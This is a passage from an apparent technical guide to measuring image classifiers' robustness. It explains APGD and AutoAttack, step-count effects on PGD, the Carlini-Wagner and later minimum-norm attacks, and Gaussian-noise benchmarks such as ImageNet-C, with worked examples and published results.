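Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the tester need only choose the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole region within the budget, and halves the step size when progress slows. With 100 steps, it considers halving after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

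- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After each halving, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. This momentum smooths out sudden changes of direction. If the tester allows more steps, the checkpoints come later and the exploration lasts longer, so the loss climbs more slowly but ends higher.

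Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with the models' average accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best.

### A second loss

Changing the loss made a bigger difference than automating the step size. Cross-entropy has a weakness that lets an overconfident model look robust. Its gradient is

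(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities. If the model gives the true class a probability of almost 1, all the factors in front of the gradients are almost 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision and may round them to exactly 0, and then PGD has no direction to follow.

Multiplying the cat picture's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by 1,000 leaves the label unchanged, but the computer then rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost all entries of the gradient were zero and PGD had almost no effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, which left all the model's decisions unchanged, PGD found far more errors.

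Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = − (z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator is the margin, so DLR is positive when the model makes an error. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits. For the cat, DLR is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53, and it stays the same when the logits are multiplied by 1,000 (−1,000/1,900). Across the 43 models, accuracy under APGD averaged 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The margin alone was almost as effective on average (49.46%), but on some models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR.

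An attack can overestimate a single model's robustness by much more than it does on average. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under a targeted version with DLR. Someone who ran only the first attack, however many steps they used, might have reported the model as one of the most robust in the world.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds.

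- APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and no restarts.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, which tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits one after another.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes. It approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for the nearest point on the other side. An error counts if it lies within ε.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

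FAB and Square Attack are included for models on which both versions of APGD fail. One CIFAR-10 defence made the classifier's output discontinuous, so its gradients were of little use to attacks. It kept 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy under the two APGD attacks, and FAB found no errors beyond those on clean images, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images reduced accuracy on them to 8.0%. The attacks also succeed on different images. Another model kept at least 31.19% accuracy under each attack separately but 29.35% under all four together.

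Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it lowered accuracy below the figure in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy, which was obtained using a form of PGD with 180 restarts. For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail.

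Mądry and colleagues published two of their networks and invited others to attack them, so both have been tested against increasingly strong attacks. The figures up to PGD with restarts come from the project's leaderboards, *cifar10 challenge* and *mnist challenge*, and the last row comes from Croce and Hein.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | MNIST network, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.55% | 96.36% |
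| PGD, one run | 47.04% (20 steps) | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 45.21% (10 restarts) | 89.62% (50 restarts) |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On MNIST, Square Attack alone reached 88.56%, lower than the 90.57% that each version of APGD reached. On CIFAR-10, it was the weakest of the four attacks.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images per model. RobustBench, the public ranking, also scores models with it. However, its creators recommended it as a minimum test, and an attack adapted to a particular model can still do better. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it ahead of the current leader at 73.71%. APGD with a workaround for one component of that model lowered its accuracy to 73.10%,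 so it ranks second.

### Ten steps and two hundred

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much apparent robustness disappears when PGD gets more steps at the same ε. ("Budget" in their title means compute.) They tested 42 pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They froze each encoder's weights and trained a linear classifier on top to distinguish 100 ImageNet classes. They used the same 994 images and the same L2 limit, ε = 0.25, for every encoder.

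The short attack had ten steps and the long one 200. Both were run on each image five times with a step size of ε/4 and five times with ε/10, and the researchers kept the perturbation that lowered the margin most. They also considered the FGSM perturbation, so PGD could never be weaker than FGSM. An image counted as surviving if the true class still scored higher than the class that had been its closest rival on the clean image. The survival rate excludes images that the model misclassified before the attack, so it is somewhat higher than robust accuracy.

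ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer network, had a survival rate of 60.1% after ten steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. The short attack may be weak partly because ten steps of ε/10 can travel only ε in total. But the large losses also occurred with ten steps of ε/4, which can travel 2.5ε and so satisfy the usual rule.

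The extra steps can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary untargeted APGD, ConvNeXt-Small had 55.5% accuracy after ten steps and ResNet-18 had 39.8%. After 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Small had fallen to 28.0%, below ResNet-18 at 38.1%.

Long attacks are expensive: going from ten to 200 steps raised the recorded attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the results of the short attack. They used four numbers for each image:

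- M, the margin on the clean image;
- P, the largest fall in the margin that the budget would allow if the margin were linear, which for L2 is ε times the length of its gradient;
- F, the actual fall after one FGSM step;
- D, the actual fall after PGD.

Dividing by P puts all images and models on one scale:

margin slack λ = M / P

one-step shortfall κ = (P − F) / P

drift ρ = (D − F) / P

The margin left after the attack, divided by P, is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, and the image survives if this is positive. Suppose M is 3, P is 2, F is 1.2 and D is 2 after ten steps. The slack λ is 1.5, the shortfall κ is 0.4 and the drift ρ is 0.4, which leaves 0.5, so the image survives. If 200 steps raise D to 3.2, the drift rises to 1.0, the sum falls to −0.1 and the image fails. The slack and shortfall stay the same because they depend only on the clean image and the single step.

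Drift is thus the extra damage that PGD does beyond FGSM. If the margin were linear, one step would be optimal and drift would be zero. A large drift after ten steps means that the margin curves and that PGD has gained by turning away from its first direction, so more steps may well do more damage. In 600 perturbations examined in detail, drift closely tracked the gain from moving at right angles to the initial gradient.

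The pattern is visible in eight of the encoders.

| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Points of survival lost from 10 to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all 42 encoders, the points lost by 200 steps had a correlation of +0.811 with median drift after ten steps, but −0.006 with the survival rate after ten steps. The survival rate after a short attack, which is the usual measure of robustness, therefore did not predict which models would collapse under a longer one.

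The result held with different attacks and models. The correlation was +0.882 on 11 further encoders and +0.819 in an L∞ test comparing 10 steps with 100. Many of the 42 encoders are closely related, though, and allowing for this gave a 95% interval of +0.423 to +0.945 for the main figure. The correlation also depends on perturbation size. The L∞ test used a budget of only 0.375/255, chosen so that most models would keep enough accuracy after the short attack for a longer one to reduce it further. At 1/255, the median model kept just 6.15% accuracy after ten steps, and the correlation fell to +0.388.

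A model can look stable after ten steps because shortfall and drift cancel out. FGSM does much less damage than the linear prediction and PGD makes up the difference, so the total looks the same as for a model with little of either. DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny had almost the same difference between drift and shortfall, but SwinV2-Tiny lost 37.4 points more. Huang and colleagues also took images that had survived 200 steps on five encoders and attacked them with 500 steps. Of the 283 images where shortfall and drift were both high, 79 failed, compared with none of the 478 where both were low.

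Training can reduce the collapse. The researchers added small trainable layers to ViT-B/16 and compared an existing method that makes the loss more linear with their own, which penalises drift while protecting the margin. Survival after 200 steps rose from 8.3% to 33.2% with the existing method and 37.9% with the new one. On Swin-B, the existing method reduced drift more than the new one, but it reduced the margin slack too, and survival after 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points, compared with 25.7 for the new method.

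Four encoders that other researchers had already made robust lost no accuracy when the attack went from ten to 200 steps. Their margins were so large relative to this budget that even the longer attack had little effect. Extra steps still matter at budgets that can fool such models. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, they reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, a far smaller loss than for ViT-B/16.

Someone with many undefended models and little compute can use drift to choose which ones to test with the long attack. If Huang and colleagues had had enough compute to run it on only 11 of their 42 encoders, picking those with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Picking those with the highest survival rate would have found five, and picking at random would have found between four and five on average.

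## The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD need a budget before they start, and for each image they show only whether they caused an error within it. If PGD succeeds at 8/255, the tester doesn't learn whether 7/255 or 1/255 would have been enough. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no budget and measures a distance instead:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, provided that the model mislabels x + δ and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

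This is harder than PGD's problem, where a projection enforces the budget after every step. No such simple projection can enforce the condition that the model must be wrong, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) points out.

### A penalty in place of the condition

Carlini and Wagner dropped the condition and added a penalty for failing to meet it:

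minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖₂² is the squared length of the perturbation. The function f is positive while the model is right and falls to zero when it errs. The constant c sets how much causing an error counts compared with keeping the perturbation short. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum in 2013, with cross-entropy as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and got the best results from a difference between logits. In the untargeted form that Rony and colleagues give, it is

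f(x + δ) = max(margin at x + δ, −κ)

where κ is a confidence setting, normally 0. For the cat picture with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for truck, f is 1.0. The original attack is targeted, so it uses the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With truck as the target, f is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.

When κ is 0, f has no effect while the model misclassifies the image, so gradient descent only shortens the perturbation. Once the label becomes correct again, f moves the image back toward misclassification. The image therefore ends up close to the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal, and the tester keeps the shortest perturbation that caused an error.

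### Why cross-entropy did worse

On MNIST, the attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but it made larger changes to the images than with the logit difference. The mean L2 distances with cross-entropy were 2.46 for the easiest target class, 4.35 for an average one and 7.76 for the hardest, compared with 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 with the logit difference. Three other losses that, like cross-entropy, were computed from probabilities succeeded on only 17% to 24% of images for the hardest class.

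The trouble is that c stays the same throughout a descent while the gradient of a probability-based loss changes enormously. In a model with two classes, the slope of the true label's cross-entropy with respect to the margin has a size of

1 / (1 + e^margin)

At a margin of 14, this is about 0.0000008. At the decision boundary, where the margin is 0, it is 0.5, roughly 600,000 times as large. A c large enough to start changing the image is therefore far too large near the boundary. There the penalty far outweighs the distance term, and descent follows the steepest route to an error, however large the perturbation becomes.

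Carlini and Wagner measured a similar change in real networks. The average gradient of the loss was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the straight line between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9, so one value of c can work for the whole descent.

### Finding c

Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 5 for each unit of L2 distance in the best direction. The nearest error is then 0.2 away. Up to that point, the attack minimises

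d² + c(1 − 5d)

where d is the distance, and the minimum is at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, descent stops at 0.1, where the margin is still 0.5, and the attack fails. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at 0.2.

In this linear example, a larger c would also lead to 0.2. In a real network, a larger c can make the first steps depend almost entirely on f and head towards a more distant part of the boundary. In an MNIST experiment, values of c below 0.1 rarely caused an error, while values above 1 always did but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance achieved with the best c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

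The attack has to repeat its search for the constant c on every image. When Rony and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the best values of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models with adversarial training often needed higher values than undefended ones.

The attack takes a lot of compute. To compare the seven losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and target class, with 10,000 steps of the optimiser Adam for each, or 200,000 gradient computations in total. PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts needs one thousandth as many. Fewer Adam steps would usually have been enough, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. Gradient descent can get stuck near a poor solution, so they recommend several random starting points, no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

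### Valid pixels and whole brightness steps

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner replace the pixel values with new variables w, which can be any real numbers:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. For w = −3, 0 and 3, the pixel values are 0.0025, 0.5 and 0.9975 respectively. The optimiser can therefore change w freely without producing an invalid image.

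Carlini and Wagner also tried two kinds of clipping in place of the tanh substitution. Clipping the image after every step can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image between their updates. Clipping inside the objective makes the gradient zero once a value is well outside the range, so nothing brings the value back. On MNIST, with the logit difference as f and the easiest target class, the mean distance was 1.94 with tanh, 1.95 with clipping after every step and 2.18 with clipping inside the objective. The tanh substitution is convenient, but the attack's strength comes mainly from the choice of f.

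The search treats brightness as continuous, so Carlini and Wagner round the result to the nearest whole brightness step. If rounding undoes the error, they change one value at a time until the error returns. This restored the error every time. Rounding hardly affects FGSM with ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 steps, but an L2 distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 is a typical change of only 0.8 steps per value. A tester who skips the rounding may report errors that disappear when the image is saved.

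### The confidence setting κ

If κ is 10, f keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 10 logits. This pushes the image well past the boundary, so the distance it moves no longer estimates how close the nearest error is. Leaving κ at 0 is better for estimating that distance.

A higher κ helps produce images that also fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tried the images on the other. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching close to 100% at 20. Because κ is measured in logits, the same value is easier to reach on a model with larger logits.

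### The L∞ variant

Simply putting the L∞ norm in place of the L2 norm works badly, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm penalises only the change of 0.50. One step may lower it to 0.49 while the other change rises to 0.50, and the next step may reverse this. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

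minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change is below it, the search multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. The search ends when this no longer works. Getting from 1 down to 0.013 takes about 41 reductions. For each threshold, the search starts with a very small c and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

### The 2016 results

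Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones against an undefended network, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DeepFool, one of the earlier attacks, approximates the model as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary until the label changes. "Iterative FGSM" takes many small FGSM steps, like PGD without the random start. The table gives mean distances, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

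| Attack | Norm | Easiest class | Average class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterative FGSM | L∞ | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The Carlini-Wagner attack's L2 perturbations were a fifth the size of DeepFool's. In L∞, the attack did far better than FGSM but barely better than iterative FGSM, which found smaller perturbations for the easiest target class. FGSM's average perturbation of 0.029 excludes the 49% of attempts that failed, so it understates how much worse FGSM did.

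The network labelled only 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An image it mislabels has a distance of 0 for the easiest class, so the mean distance of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.21 for the images it labels correctly.

The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, which had appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network on the probabilities that another network assigns, dividing the logits by a constant such as 100 during training but not afterwards. The finished network's logits are therefore about 100 times larger than usual, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by working on logits, and it succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the mean L2 distance for an average target from 0.33 to 0.60, so it made errors somewhat harder to reach, but much less than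 the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

### From distances to robust accuracy

The magnitude of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation results from a search that uses c and κ as settings. Readers therefore can't tell from "Carlini-Wagner with c = 1" how large the perturbations were.

The distances can be turned into robust accuracy at any budget, without running the attack again. Suppose the attack finds these L2 distances for ten images:

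0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.22, 0.31, 0.36, 0.48, 0.55, 0.71, 0.90

Six of the ten perturbations are larger than 0.25, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is 60%. Three are larger than 0.5, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 30%. An image on which the attack fails counts as surviving at every ε.

These percentages, like those from any attack, are upper limits on robust accuracy. If a better attack shortened all ten distances by a fifth, they would fall to 50% at ε = 0.25 and 20% at ε = 0.5.

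The mean distance can be misleading when the attack fails on some images. The mean for the ten images is 0.394. If the attack failed on the last image and the tester averaged only the other nine, the mean would drop to 0.338, making the attack look stronger. The median would stay at 0.335 if the tester counted the failed image as infinitely far away. Readers need to know the success rate and whether the attack was targeted to interpret a mean distance.

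### Two meanings of "CW"

Many papers use "CW" to mean a different attack, PGD run at a fixed ε with the Carlini-Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy. This version has no c and doesn't minimize the size of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues used the name this way in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps of "CW" at 8/255 and 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy after 40 steps was 94.0% under "CW", 93.9% under "CW+", which sets κ to 50, and 93.2% under ordinary PGD.

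Someone who mistakes these figures for results of the original attack might conclude that a search for minimum distances is weaker than PGD, but the figures provide no evidence for that. The way a result is reported usually shows which attack was used. Accuracy at a single L∞ budget, with a step count, suggests PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Mean or median distances, along with a search over c, suggest the original attack.

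### Minimum-norm attacks without a search for c

Later researchers mainly tried to get rid of the repeated runs for different values of c. Rony and colleagues did so with Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an L2 attack that adjusts the length of the perturbation as it goes. At each step, DDN

1. moves a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient of cross-entropy;
2. makes the allowed length slightly smaller if the current image is already an error, and slightly larger if it isn't;
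3. rescales the perturbation to exactly that length and clips the image to the valid range.

With a factor of 5%, for example, a length of 0.300 becomes 0.315 after a failure and 0.285 after a success. Near the boundary, failures and successes alternate, and each pair shortens the perturbation by 0.25% (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975) while the gradient steps keep improving its direction. DDN can use cross-entropy because it uses only the gradient's direction, not its size.

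Rony and colleagues' DDN attack took less than 10 minutes on 1,000 ImageNet images and found smaller untargeted perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which took more than 35 hours.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN's idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient until it finds its first misclassification. If the margin is 1 and falls by 5 per unit of distance, FMN tries a perturbation of length 0.2. After the first misclassification, it raises and lowers the limit on the perturbation's length as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller factors so that the search converges. FMN uses the logit difference as its loss and lets the perturbation be shorter than the current limit. DDN always rescales the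 perturbation to the limit, which would hinder the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing only a few pixels.

Two other attacks, ALMA and PDPGD, also use a weight similar to c but update it during a single run. ALMA is based on the augmented Lagrangian method from optimisation, and PDPGD stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent.

### How far off the distances can be

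In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack that starts with an image the model already assigns to another class, moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, and then follows the boundary to the closest point it can find. They compared it with Carlini-Wagner and DDN on 1,000 images per model. They ran every attack five times for each of its settings, and tried up to 96 combinations of settings for Carlini-Wagner. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

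| Model | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, a variant of adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
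| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The Carlini-Wagner distances were close to the best on four of the six models, but almost three times as long as the best on the robust MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. At an L2 budget of 2, a tester who had only the Carlini-Wagner results would have reported that network's robust accuracy as above 50% when it was below 50%. Brendel and colleagues suggest that such attacks can get stuck because they pass through regions far from the boundary, where gradients may be misleading.

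Carlini-Wagner beat DDN on both ImageNet models, although Rony and colleagues had found the opposite on another ImageNet network. Which attack does better evidently depends on the model and on how carefully the tester tunes each attack. Carlini-Wagner needs more tuning than most. Its results worsened by almost 50% when the learning rate (Adam's step size) was ten times too large or too small. It also often needed several hundred queries to get close to its final distance, compared with 10 to 20 for the new attack.

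### AttackBench

The largest comparison is AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. For each image, they took the shortest distance that any attack had found, and they scored each attack by how close its own distances came to these.

Suppose a model labels two images correctly, and the shortest known distances are 0.2 and 0.4. The larger distance, 0.4, is the upper limit, and the mean is 0.3, which is 0.1 below the limit. An attack that finds 0.25 and 0.4 has a mean of 0.325, which is 0.075 below the limit, so it scores 0.075/0.1, or 75%. An attack that finds nothing within the limit scores 0%.

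The table shows L2 scores on five CIFAR-10 models. Where several libraries implement the same attack, it uses the version with the best average.

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN | ALMA | PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 90.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 94.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 68.5% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 81.3% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 62.5% | 82.7% |
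| Certified defence | 58.2% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 54.9% |
| Defence based on gradient masking | 79.0% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 37.6% | 83.5% |
| Average | 81.8% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 76.0% | 75.9% |

DDN and FMN beat Carlini-Wagner on all five models. ALMA was the best of the five attacks on two models and the worst on two others, so newer attacks aren't necessarily reliable. PDPGD did much better in L∞, where it averaged 90.8%.

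The compute limit puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search for c into the 2,000 passes, although most implementations allow 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. A longer run might therefore score higher. The limit does less to explain the L∞ variant's result. It averaged 62.5% in one library, slightly below FGSM at 62.9%, even though FGSM used only 20 backward passes per image.

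The results also depend on the library. On the model trained with extra generated data, the L2 attack succeeded on at least 99% of images in three libraries, but on 72.9% in Torchattacks and 61.2% in ART. With no limit on the perturbation, a success rate below 100% means that the attack isn't working properly. A tester who calculated robust accuracy from ART's distances would have reported at least 38.8% at any perturbation budget.

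### Using the attack in 2026

The original attack is no longer sound as the only basis for a robustness figure. In L2, DDN and FMN are better first choices because they need less compute and no search for c. In L∞, FMN and PDPGD are much stronger than the Carlini-Wagner variant. Scionis and colleagues chose six L2 attacks for their 2026 evaluations, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDPGD, but not Carlini-Wagner.

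The Carlini-Wagner attack can still serve as an additional attack in L2. Every error it finds is a real misclassification, so keeping the shortest distance that any attack finds for each image can only improve the estimate. On the two ImageNet models that Brendel and colleagues tested, adding it to DDN would have improved on DDN alone. It is also the right attack for checking a published Carlini-Wagner result, and setting a high κ remains a simple way to make images that other models also misclassify. Anyone who uses it to measure distances should set κ to 0, try several learning rates, and treat a success rate below 100% as a fault in the attack.

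## Gaussian noise

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all search for a perturbation that makes the model err, while the Gaussian noise test adds random numbers to the pixel values. This test measures a classifier's average performance under disturbances that nobody designed to fool it, such as the grain in a photograph taken in dim light.

### Running the test

For each image, the tester goes through four steps:

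1. Draw a separate random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Add the numbers to the image.
3. Clip the result to the valid range.
4. Run the model and check the label.

About 68% of the draws lie between −σ and σ, and about 95% between −2σ and 2σ. With σ = 0.08, roughly two thirds of the draws are no larger in magnitude than 20 of the 255 brightness steps, and about one in twenty is larger than 40. The test needs one forward pass per image and no gradients, so it also works on a model whose weights the tester can't read.

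Clipping matters more with Gaussian noise than in the other tests because the changes are larger. A black pixel can only get brighter, so half of the noise draws have no effect on it, and on average it brightens by about 0.4σ, or 0.15 at σ = 0.38. White pixels darken by the same amount, so strong noise also lowers the image's contrast. At this σ, clipping affects even a mid-grey value of 0.5 in 19% of draws.

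Gaussian noise is a simplified model of camera noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* associates it with low light and treats shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete units, as a separate corruption. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses Gaussian noise to model random errors in sensor readout and simulates stuck pixels and column patterns separately.

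When comparing several models, a tester should give them all the same noisy images, so that no model gets easier noise by chance. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text.

### The ImageNet-C levels

Many published noise results come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images (Hendrycks and Dietterich, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, 2019). The σ values below come from yamle, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code.

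| Level | σ, ImageNet-C | In brightness steps | σ, CIFAR-10-C | In brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 0.09 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 0.10 | 26 |

The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C has a lower σ than level 2 of ImageNet-C. Noise with the same σ makes small images harder to classify than large ones, because fewer pixels cover the object and the noise averages out less. The library has a third set of σ values, from 0.04 to 0.18, for 64 by 64 pixel images. "Severity 3" can therefore mean a σ of 0.08, 0.12 or 0.18, so a report should state σ.

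An evaluation should also state the pixel scale for σ. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, reports accuracy at σ = 30. This value only makes sense on the 0-to-255 scale and equals 0.118 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Little is known about how the noise levels in ImageNet-C were chosen. The ImageNet-C paper describes the corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", but it does not list or explain the σ values. In ImageNet-C, σ grows by a factor of 1.44 to 1.5 from one level to the next. In CIFAR-10-C, it grows by 0.02 in each of the first two steps and by 0.01 in each of the last two.

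*CrowdCC* uses noise levels of only 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050, all milder than level 1 of ImageNet-C. These values must be on the 0-to-1 scale, since on the 0-to-255 scale even 0.050 would vanish when pixel values are rounded. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of artificial distortions, sets its highest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer do no better than guessing, and spaces the other levels so that performance declines gradually.

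At severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, the noise may destroy the information needed to recognise the object, in which case we can learn little about the model from an error. Yet *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in using only severity 5. Reporting each level separately lets readers exclude the highest one if they doubt that a person could still label the images.

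### Corruption Error

ImageNet-C combines the five levels into a Corruption Error (CE), which compares the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. A score of 100 means the model makes as many errors as AlexNet on that corruption. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average score over all 15 corruptions.

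The division keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels, but only 56.5% when the corruption is a change of brightness. According to the ImageNet-C paper, any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. *uTHCD-C* uses VGG16-BN instead, so its scores can't be compared with those from ImageNet-C.

In the original tests, ResNet-50, then a strong standard network, scored 80 for Gaussian noise and had an mCE of 76.7. The score of 80 corresponds to an error rate of about 71% (0.80 × 88.6%), compared with 23.9% on clean images.

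A second score, the Relative Corruption Error, subtracts the clean error rate from both models first. AlexNet's clean error rate was 43.5%, which gives

(70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1 ≈ 1.04

or a relative score of 104. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but only because it started from a much better clean accuracy. The noise itself cost it slightly more.

### Results from newer models

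The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *NEO* (2025) includes tests of two sizes of vision transformer on samples of 512 ImageNet-C images. Under Gaussian noise, ViT-Small labelled 33.4% correctly and ViT-Large 63.1%. The paper's own method, which re-centres a model's internal features while the model is in use, raised these figures to 36.0% and 64.5%, so the choice of model mattered far more than re-centring. These figures can be compared fairly with ResNet-50's 29% only if both tests used the same mix of severity levels.

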